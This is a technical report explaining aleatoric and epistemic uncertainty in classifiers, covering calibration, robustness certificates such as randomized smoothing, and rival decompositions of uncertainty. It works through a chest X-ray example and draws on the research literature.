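# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in classifiers, and what a robustness certificate conveys

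## Classifier scores, calibration and robustness certificates

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its answer can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even if one knew exactly how often each class occurs among cases with the same input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those frequencies. A robustness certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that the classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes by less than a stated amount. Researchers developed these proofs after discovering that tiny alterations to an image can change a neural network's answer.

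Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" rather than "no pneumonia" and shows the physician a score of 0.55 and a certified radius of 0.95, which is large for a robustness certificate. The score suggests uncertainty and the radius seems reassuring, but the two are compatible because they measure different things.

### Scores and the true label distribution

The last layer of a typical network computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. A softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into class probabilities:

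p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add up to one. For the X-ray, logits of 0.2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia" give 0.55 and 0.45. The largest class probability, here 0.55, is the confidence score. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lists this score as the simplest way to measure a network's uncertainty. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula.

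The scores add up to one by arithmetic, which does not make a score of 0.55 for pneumonia a real-world frequency. The relevant frequencies are given by the true label distribution, p*(y|x), which is the probability of each label y among cases that share the input x. If a hospital could gather every patient whose X-ray was identical to this one and establish each diagnosis, the share with pneumonia would be p*(pneumonia|x). That share might be 0.55, or it might be 0.98 and the network has not learned enough to predict it. One image with one recorded diagnosis is not enough to distinguish these cases.

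### Calibration

Researchers therefore check scores in bulk. Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and the share of predictions that are correct at each score. It is perfect when

P(prediction correct | score = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

The common measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error. One sorts N test inputs into bins by score, compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

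ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |share correct in bin m − mean score in bin m|

Suppose a hospital tests the network on 1,000 labelled X-rays.

| Scores in bin | Images | Mean score | Share correct | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.051, all of it from scores that are too high. Overconfidence is typical. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that miscalibration in the networks of the time grew worse even as their error rates fell. Däubener and colleagues add that standard networks tend to give high scores even to inputs they misclassify and to out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data.

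Temperature scaling can reduce miscalibration and takes little compute. It divides all the logits by a single number chosen to fit held-out data. This leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because the largest logit stays the largest.

Good calibration does not show whether any one image is ambiguous. In the lowest bin of the table, 55 of 100 predictions are right. This would happen if every image there were ambiguous, with p*(y|x) at 0.55 for the predicted class, or if all 100 were clear-cut and the network got 45 of them wrong. Calibration also does not rule out confident mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling to every classifier before searching for them, so that any it found would be systematic errors rather than artefacts of poor calibration.

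### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the worst case of a noisy input. Finding one takes little computation, but random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large. The usual measure of a perturbation's size is the ℓ2 norm, ‖d‖, which is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's illustrations, a standard network classifies a small photograph with a gap of 10.2 between its two largest outputs. A softmax layer would turn that gap into a score above 0.999, yet a perturbation of norm 0.07 is enough to close it.

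Many early defences consisted of training a network against known attacks, and many of them failed once somebody devised a better attack. A certificate removes the dependence on known attacks. For a classifier F and an input x, a robustness certificate with certified radius R is a proof that

F(x + d) = F(x) for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ R.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that a perturbation of norm 1.0 to an image with 256 brightness levels could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The definition of a certificate includes neither the true label nor p*(y|x). Brau and colleagues conclude that a certificate guarantees stability but not accuracy. When a network misclassifies x with high confidence, a certificate shows only that it gives the same wrong answer for every input within the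 radius.

Methods for producing certificates fall into two families. Deterministic methods compute a bound from the network's weights. Some hand the network to a solver as a system of constraints, which is exact but intractable for large networks; others, such as interval bound propagation, settle for a looser and cheaper bound. A third route is to build the network so that its outputs cannot change faster than a known rate L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of change in the input. The certificate then follows from one run of the network:

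R = (largest output − second largest output) / (√2 × L)

Brau and colleagues compared a network of this type, with L = 1, with the standard one on the same photograph. The L = 1 network's certified radius was about 0.24, which by the formula means a gap of only 0.34 between its top two outputs. A softmax layer would turn that gap into a score below 0.6. So this network tolerates a change more than three times as large as the one that fools the standard network, even though its top two outputs are nearly tied and the standard network's score is above 0.999.

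"Deterministic" describes the theorem, and software that implements it can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certifier of this kind, found exploitable flaws in an existing implementation. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although attacks produced many adversarial examples within that radius.

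### Randomized smoothing

The other family is probabilistic. Its main method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved the radius formula that is now standard.

1. Take any base classifier f and choose a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier F returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every pixel of x.
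2. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (they used 100), run f on each, and note the most frequent class.
3. Draw a much larger fresh batch (they used 100,000) and count the votes for that class. A fresh batch is necessary because the first one may have favoured the winner by luck.
4. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound p on the winner's true share of the votes. The procedure allows an error rate α, here 0.001: the chance that p overstates the true share.
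5. If p exceeds one half, return the class with R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Otherwise abstain.

If σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels about 95,200 of the 100,000 copies "pneumonia", the lower bound p is 0.95. The certified radius is then 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.25 × 1.645, or about 0.41. The radius would be 0.17 with p = 0.75 and 0.58 with p = 0.99.

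Shifting the input by d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. For their proof, Cohen and colleagues found the worst case, which is the base classifier that loses votes fastest under the shift among all those that give the winner a share of at least p at x. It has a flat boundary at right angles to d, and its winner keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.2 leaves "pneumonia" with at least 80% of the votes, and a shift of 0.41 could bring it down to one half. "Pneumonia" therefore keeps its majority under every shift shorter than 0.41. The argument assumes nothing about f, so the method works for networks far too large for exact verification, and also for a badly trained f.

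The number of sampled copies limits how large R can be. Suppose that all 100,000 copies agree. If the winner's true share were p, a unanimous vote would have probability p^100,000, which falls to 0.001 when p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This is the highest lower bound on p that 100,000 copies can give at that error rate. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.95, even if f returns "pneumonia" for every possible input and the true radius is infinite. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 1.09. Increasing σ raises it faster, but the added noise also hides the content of the image. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

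The X-ray's two numbers are compatible. If the network gives every noisy copy a score of about 0.55 for "pneumonia", each copy still counts as a full vote, so the vote is unanimous and R is 0.95. A copy classified with a score of 51% counts exactly as much as one with 99%, a loss of information that Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) identified in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*. Temperature scaling changes the score without changing the radius. Dividing the logits by 0.05 would raise the X-ray's score from 0.55 to 0.98, and dividing them by 2 would lower it to 0.52, but neither changes any votes, so the certified radius stays at 0.95. The vote share of nearly 1 measures how often the network gives the same answer under noise of a chosen strength. It is neither a confidence score nor an estimate of p*(pneumonia|x).

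### Certified accuracy

Researchers use labelled test inputs to compare methods. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of these inputs that a classifier gets right and certifies to at least r. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and it falls as r grows.

The largest gains since 2019 have come from cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. A diffusion model is a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. The proof still holds because the cleaner and the classifier together are another base classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observed that the cleaned images differ systematically from the originals, and trained the classifier on the cases where the difference did the most damage. Among deterministic methods, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*,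 scaled a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to about two billion parameters. On ImageNet the certified accuracies compare as follows.

| Method | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | – | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Smoothing with diffusion, Hedayatnia and colleagues | – | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Deterministic, Hu and colleagues | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – |

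The figures in the middle row come from 100 test images, so each could be off by about nine percentage points, but smoothing still has a wide lead at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, the deterministic network reached 81.7% at radius 0.14 using generated training images.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing certificates are unfit for security-critical uses because they can be false at a rate of up to 0.1%. This matters less to a physician, because a false certificate is far rarer than a wrong diagnosis from the same classifier. Computation time is a more practical obstacle, since certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

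The choice of noise level σ is a further constraint, because larger radii call for more noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed model to set the noise level for each image, certify that this setting is stable, and report the smaller of the two radii. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet they gained 17.1% over earlier work, with about 60% more computation when the classifier runs. The trade-off is now milder but remains. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and still lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

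The certified accuracy of 64% was measured on a labelled test set, whereas the physician's X-ray has no label yet. The classifier was right on 79% of the unperturbed test images, so about 15 in every 100 were correct but lacked a certificate reaching radius 1.0. It was wrong or abstained on the other 21. Its wrong answers can also have valid certificates, some perhaps with large radii, but certified accuracy does not count them.

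## What aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean

The X-ray's score of 0.55 is compatible with a true share of 0.55 or 0.98. If the share is 0.55, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because nobody could get a better answer out of the image, and if it is 0.98, the uncertainty is mostly epistemic. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". The odds are the same for both guesses, but a dictionary can settle the question about the word, and nothing comparable exists for the coin.

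The distinction is about as old as probability theory, which Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) dates to the decade around 1660. *Two faces of probability*, a page on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, illustrates Hacking's idea with a die. Before the throw, a probability of one sixth describes the die, but after someone throws the die and covers it, the same probability describes only what the onlookers know. Hacking called the two faces "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, and "epistemological".

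Engineers adopted the two terms for risk analysis. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise. The terms became popular in deep learning after Kendall and Gal (2017) published *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and estimated both for every pixel in images of street scenes. The aleatoric estimate was high along the edges of objects and for distant objects, and the epistemic estimate was high on a footpath that the network had failed to recognise.

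### Definitions relative to the true label distribution

Both terms can be defined exactly for a given input x with true label distribution p*(y|x). Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that remains when p*(y|x) is known, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p*(y|x). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, points out that knowing p*(y|x) exactly would therefore remove all epistemic uncertainty at x, even if several classes remained possible.

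To turn the definitions into amounts, one needs a loss function, which sets the penalty for a prediction once the label is known. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use three quantities:

T*(x) = the model's expected loss at x, with labels drawn from p*(y|x)

A*(x) = the expected loss of the best possible prediction at x

E*(x) = T*(x) − A*(x)

A* is the aleatoric part, or Bayes risk. E* is the epistemic part, or regret, which is the extra loss the model incurs because it does not have p*(y|x). A common loss is the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. For the X-ray with its score of 0.55, the amounts in bits are as follows.

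| True share with pneumonia | Total, T* | Aleatoric, A* | Epistemic, E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The amounts depend on the loss. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate, which is 45% for such patients in the upper row and 2% in the lower. The model's regret is zero in both rows because "pneumonia" is the best single answer in each. The poor score doesn't harm the decisions of a physician who needs only the label, but it may seriously harm those of one who weighs the risk of a treatment against the probability of disease.

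Nobody can compute E* for a single new X-ray, since p*(y|x) is unknown. A low E* can also be luck, as when an untrained network outputs 0.55 for an input whose true share happens to be 0.55. A learner can instead compute an expected regret. It averages the regret it would incur if each of many candidates for p*(y|x) were the truth, weighting each candidate by its plausibility given the training data. Paplhám and colleagues note that under log loss, this average equals the mutual information between the label and the model.

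### The entropy decomposition

A single list of class probabilities cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. The probability of heads is 1/2 if we know the coin is fair, but it is also 1/2 if we know nothing about the coin and average over every possible bias, treating each as equally likely. To tell these states apart, we need a distribution over the possible label distributions, not just their average.

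In practice the candidates are often the members of an ensemble, which consists of several models trained for the same task. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual number at five to ten networks, because each is expensive to train. The spread of a single prediction p is its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which is 0 bits when one label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. For M candidate models with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average p̄, the decomposition is

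H(p̄) = (1/M) × Σ H(p_m) + I(label; model)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the candidates' own predictions serves as the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty we would expect to remain after learning which candidate is right. The mutual information I is the epistemic part.

Two equally plausible models each estimate the probability of pneumonia from two X-rays, A and B. For A, both models give 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For B, one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is again 0.5, so the total is again 1 bit. But each model's own entropy is only about 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

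Mutual information is symmetric, so the 0.53 bit is also the amount we expect to learn about which model is right from patient B's diagnosis. Before the diagnosis, the two models are equally plausible, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the patient turns out to have pneumonia, the model that gave 0.9 becomes nine times as plausible as the other, and the uncertainty falls by 0.53 bit, to 0.47 bit. Patient A's diagnosis wouldn't help us tell which model is right, because the models agree about that patient.

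A physician who sees only the averaged score gets 50% for both X-rays, but the difference would show over many patients. Suppose that 100 people share each image and that one of the two models is right. Among those with image A, about 50 will have pneumonia, and rarely fewer than 40 or more than 60. Among those with image B, the number will be either about 90 or about 10, so a hospital that budgets for 50 cases will be far off. Epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and an analyst who treats it as chance will miss the dependence. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered this the more important reason for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty in engineering.

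The terms of the decomposition describe the candidate models, which may all be wrong. If the true share for B is 0.6, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.97 bit, about twice the 0.47 bit computed from the models. Wimmer and colleagues stress that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. When a learner has no information about an input, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, but the formula still returns a single number.

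### Rival definitions

Mutual information is one of several things that researchers have called epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, sorted the definitions in use and found that some contradict each other. For epistemic uncertainty the main ones are:

- disagreement: how much the possible models differ in their predictions, which is what mutual information measures;
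- the number of surviving models: how many remain compatible with the data;
- distance from the training data: how few training examples lie near the input;
- a remainder: whatever is left of the total after subtracting the aleatoric part.

Their test case is a learner that has ruled out all but two possibilities, which are that every patient with this X-ray has pneumonia or that none does. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum, because no two predictions can differ more than 0 and 1. If it means the number of models remaining, it is close to zero, because the data have eliminated all but two of infinitely many candidates. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar X-rays the learner has seen.

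The decomposition gives these values, in bits, for four states of belief that all average to 50%.

| Possible probabilities of pneumonia | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wimmer and colleagues object to the third row. The learner there treats every value as equally likely, which represents the greatest possible ignorance, so its epistemic uncertainty should be the highest in the table, but its mutual information is 0.28. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

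However, their own axioms do not settle the matter. One requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest when all values are equally likely. Another requires that it never fall when belief spreads outwards around the same average. Such a spread turns the third row into the fourth, so together the axioms force the two rows to have equal epistemic uncertainty. The stricter version of the second axiom requires spreading to raise the uncertainty, which contradicts the first axiom.

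The two rows differ in how much more data the learner needs. If p*(y|x) can only be 0 or 1, a single diagnosed patient with the same X-ray is enough to determine it exactly. If every value is still possible, the learner needs hundreds of such patients to estimate it to within a few percentage points. Mutual information is correctly 1 bit in the fourth row because it measures how much the next label would reveal, but it is a poor guide to how much more data the learner needs.

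Distance from the training data can also differ from regret, but for a different reason. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible detector of out-of-distribution inputs compares how common an input is among unfamiliar data with how common it is among familiar data. That ratio does not involve the labels or the loss, so a scan from a new type of machine can be far from the training data while the network's prediction for it is excellent. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) would call this distance "domain uncertainty" and model the distribution of inputs separately. They observe that disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a hypothesis that no member represents, so an ensemble of five networks looks certain when they all extrapolate to the same wrong answer.

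Aleatoric uncertainty has rival definitions too. Some researchers define it as the error that the best model of a chosen class would still make with unlimited data, and others as the spread of labels in the world. These definitions give different answers when the class is too simple. Suppose a blood value is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a disease is present exactly when the value lies between 2.5 and 7.5. A model whose predicted probability must follow a straight line can do no better than predict 0.5 everywhere, however much data it gets. Aleatoric uncertainty is then 1 bit at every input under the first definition, but zero under the second, because the blood value determines whether the disease is present. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the rest of the model's total uncertainty, it is 0 bits under the first definition and 1 bit under the second.

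Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat uncertainty from an unsuitable class of models as epistemic. They call it "model uncertainty" and distinguish it from "approximation uncertainty", which is the gap between the model that training produced and the best one in the class. More data closes this gap, but removing model uncertainty requires a different class of models. They add that one can often neglect model uncertainty for flexible models such as neural networks, though approximation uncertainty tends to be high where data are sparse.

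Many papers treat "epistemic" as a synonym for "reducible by more data". Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this is inconsistent with defining epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, because in some cases all the uncertainty is mutual information, yet no amount of further training data of the same kind reduces it.

### The decision-theoretic alternative

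Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the confusion to using two words for more than two things. They find that "aleatoric" is used not only for the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, but also for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data and the average entropy of the candidate models. They find that "epistemic" conflates the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring with mutual information and with uncertainty about a network's internal parameters. Very different parameters can produce the same predictions, so uncertainty about the parameters need not affect the predictions.

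They propose to start from a decision. Somebody must choose an action a without knowing the truth z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each combination. The steps are then:

1. Take the current belief pₙ(z), formed from n training examples, and find the action aₙ with the lowest expected loss under it.
2. Define the uncertainty h[pₙ] as that lowest expected loss.
3. Specify how further data will be collected, and work out the average uncertainty that would remain after an unlimited amount of it. This is the irreducible part.
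4. Subtract it from h[pₙ] to get the reducible part.

Familiar measures of uncertainty are special cases. If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is log loss, the uncertainty is the entropy.

The scheme gives results for X-rays A and B that the entropy decomposition cannot. Suppose treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 4. With a 50% probability of pneumonia, the expected loss is 0.5 with treatment and 2 without, so the physician treats and the uncertainty is 0.5 for both images. Further diagnoses of patients with image A would change nothing, so the whole 0.5 is irreducible. For image B, they would eventually show whether the share of patients with pneumonia is 0.9 or 0.1. The physician would treat at 0.9, for an expected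 loss of 0.1, and not treat at 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.4. The average is 0.25, so half of the uncertainty is reducible.

If a missed pneumonia instead carries a loss of 20, the physician would treat whether the probability of pneumonia is 0.9 or 0.1. The expected losses are 0.1 and 0.9, which average to the original 0.5. The reducible part is zero because learning which model is right would no longer change the treatment. The mutual information is still 0.53 bit because the models' predictions differ as much as before.

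The scheme needs a loss function, a learning method and a plan for collecting data, and the quantities for unlimited data can't be obtained in practice. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data. They regard mutual information as a rough and often bad estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In experiments where a program chose which examples to have labelled, choosing by mutual information produced better models than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. Their explanation is that mutual information tracks how much the next few labels will reduce uncertainty about the parameters, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time.

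They would like their scheme to replace the two terms. Kirchhof and colleagues, who agree with most of their diagnosis, would keep the terms as rough labels, provided that authors state each time which quantity they mean. The terms are entrenched. Kirchhof and colleagues found that a new preprint with both terms in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day in 2024, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), still organises the sources of uncertainty around them.

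There is a better reason than habit. Somebody who is forced to decide at once may have no use for the distinction, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, but a physician can often postpone the decision or order another test. Paplhám and colleagues studied classifiers that may decline to answer. The aim is to answer as often as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret on the answered cases below set limits. They proved, under mild conditions, that the best rule is to answer whenever

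(1 − λ) × A*(x) + λ × E*(x) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 only the total matters, and at λ = 1 only the epistemic part. For this whole family of tasks, the two quantities are all that one needs to know about an input. The result relies on exact definitions, and it would not hold for an arbitrary pair of scores that happen to carry the same names.

### The definitions used from here on

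This report defines both terms relative to p*(y|x). Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of labels in the world, while uncertainty caused by too little data, unsuitable data or too simple a class of models is epistemic. The straight-line model of the blood value therefore has only epistemic uncertainty. Both terms also depend on the input x as the model receives it, so if x lacks a measurement that would settle the diagnosis, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric.

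On this usage, mutual information, disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data are ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, and each can be wrong. For the learner left with "every patient" or "no patient", the label is certain under either possibility. If one of them is true, there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and all of the learner's uncertainty is epistemic.

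## Where noisy inputs, missing features and scarce data belong

These definitions classify a source of error by whether the uncertainty it causes would remain if the model knew p*(y|x) exactly. The answer is clear for some sources, but researchers disagree about others, especially unrecorded features.

### Ambiguous inputs and noisy measurements

Some inputs are ambiguous in themselves. A shadow on an X-ray may look the same whether it comes from pneumonia or from an old scar, so even knowing the true probabilities p*(y|x) would not settle the diagnosis, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a plot of two overlapping classes of points. The class of a new point in the overlap stays uncertain even for a learner that knows the best possible boundary.

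An input's ambiguity depends on what produces the label. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting a customer's star rating from the text of a review. If the rating depends partly on thoughts the customer left out, even a perfect reader of the text will sometimes predict the wrong rating.

A noisy measurement creates ambiguity where there was none. Let Z be the true value and x the reading. If the reading says nothing about the label Y beyond what Z says, Gruber and colleagues show that

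Var(Y|x) = average of Var(Y|Z) + variance of E(Y|Z),

where both terms range over the true values that are compatible with the reading. In the earlier example of the blood value, the disease is present exactly when the value lies between 2.5 and 7.5. Suppose that the instrument is off by up to 1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A reading of 5 still settles the diagnosis. A reading of 3 means a true value between 2 and 4, and three quarters of that range lies above 2.5, so p*(disease|x) is 0.75. The variance of the label is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and all of it comes from the instrument.

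This uncertainty is aleatoric because x is the instrument's reading, even though a better instrument would remove it. Calling it aleatoric also assumes that the training data contain the same noise. A model trained on exact values from a research laboratory would predict disease with certainty for a reading of 3, although only 75% of patients with that reading have it. That error is epistemic, since knowing p*(y|x) would correct it.

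### The dispute over missing features

As a feature's measurement gets noisier, it carries less information, until the feature may as well be missing. Suppose a blood test would help distinguish pneumonia patients from other patients, but the hospital's records contain only images.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, count the uncertainty caused by missing features as aleatoric. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities match the population exactly. It would still make mistakes, because two patients with the same recorded features can belong to different classes. Whether this is due to chance or to an unrecorded feature, the class probabilities given the recorded features express all the remaining uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree as long as the list of features is fixed. In their illustration, two classes overlap along a single feature and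 separate completely once a second feature is added.

Kumar and colleagues take the opposite view when introducing one of their experiments, attributing epistemic uncertainty to a "lack of useful features" as well as to a lack of representative training data. They do not argue for this, but one could argue that the patient either has pneumonia or does not, so a physician who lacks the blood test is ignorant of a fact, much like somebody without a Swahili dictionary. "Lack of useful features" may also mean something narrower, since deep-learning researchers often use "features" for the patterns that a network extracts from an image. Uncertainty from failing to learn a useful pattern is epistemic on any of these accounts.

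For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. The same network examining the same image can therefore have epistemic uncertainty in a hospital with a laboratory and aleatoric uncertainty in a field clinic without one. The type of uncertainty can also change over time. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the argument to a chatbot that can ask the user follow-up questions. Its uncertainty is epistemic while it can still ask, becomes aleatoric when it stops asking, and becomes epistemic again if it finds another question. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that modellers use the two terms only to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

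Each choice has a drawback. If uncertainty from missing features always counts as epistemic, very little uncertainty is aleatoric. Gruber and colleagues point out that even the roll of a die becomes predictable once one has measured its starting position and every movement. If the classification depends on the modeller's options, the label helps the modeller decide what to do, but two hospitals with identical networks and patients may classify the same uncertainty differently, and no data about the patients could show that either is wrong.

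If uncertainty from missing features counts as aleatoric, its amount depends on the recorded input and the population, and one could in principle estimate it by following up many patients with the same image. The definitions relative to p*(y|x) classify it this way. The drawback is that "aleatoric" no longer means "irreducible", because the hospital can reduce the uncertainty by ordering the blood test. Gruber and colleagues dislike the word "irreducible" because it directs attention to the size of the data set and away from the choice of what to record.

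Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. With 1,000 diagnosed patients whose images are identical, a hospital can estimate the share with pneumonia to within about three percentage points. If it also records ten yes-or-no findings, there are 1,024 possible combinations, with an average of about one patient each. To estimate the share for each combination, the hospital must then assume something about how the findings combine.

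Young gives an extreme case, which a faulty test kit can illustrate. Half of the patients with a certain image are ill, and the hospital knows this, so the uncertainty about each diagnosis is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. One of these patients then tests positive, but the whole batch of kits is equally likely to be sound or reversed. A positive result means the patient is ill if the batch is sound and healthy if it is reversed. The probability of illness is still one half and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is now epistemic, because anyone who knew the state of the batch would know the diagnosis.

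### What an omitted feature does to the variance

Gruber and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of Y given x. When a feature Z is missing, this variance has two parts:

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x,Z)] + E[(E(Y|x,Z) − E(Y|x))²]

Both averages are over the values of Z among cases with input x. The left term is the average variance that would remain if Z were known. The right term is the average squared bias, where the bias is the error in the predicted mean from leaving Z out.

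Let Y be 1 if a patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise. In a group where a share p of patients has pneumonia, the variance of Y is p(1 − p). Suppose 20% of patients with a certain image would test positive on the blood test.

| Group | Share of patients | Share with pneumonia | Variance within group | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would test positive | 20% | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1296 |
| Would test negative | 80% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0081 |
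| Weighted average | – | 0.14 | 0.0880 | 0.0324 |

Without the test, the visible variance is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204, which is the sum of 0.0880 and 0.0324. The dispute over missing features concerns the 0.0324 part, about 27% of the total. Gruber and colleagues observe that this part is epistemic relative to a model that includes Z, although it is aleatoric for a model without Z.

A network that has learned p*(y|x) perfectly gives all these patients a 14% probability of pneumonia. The visible variance is therefore 0.12 for everyone, but the real variance is about 0.05 for patients who would test negative and 0.25 for those who would test positive. Patients who would test positive have a 50% probability of pneumonia, so their uncertainty is 1 bit rather than the visible 0.58 bits. They still get the same fairly reassuring 14% as everyone else, and further training on images would not change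 that.

Gruber and colleagues prove that the visible variance can be too small for some values of Z, but not for all of them. Their examples use a numerical outcome, such as days in hospital. Suppose Z splits the patients into two equal groups with variances of 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. If the group averages differ by 1, each lies 0.5 from the overall average, so the squared bias is 0.25. The visible variance is then 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, which overstates the uncertainty for both groups. If the group averages are equal, the visible variance is only 0.15, which understates the uncertainty for the group whose variance is 0.2.

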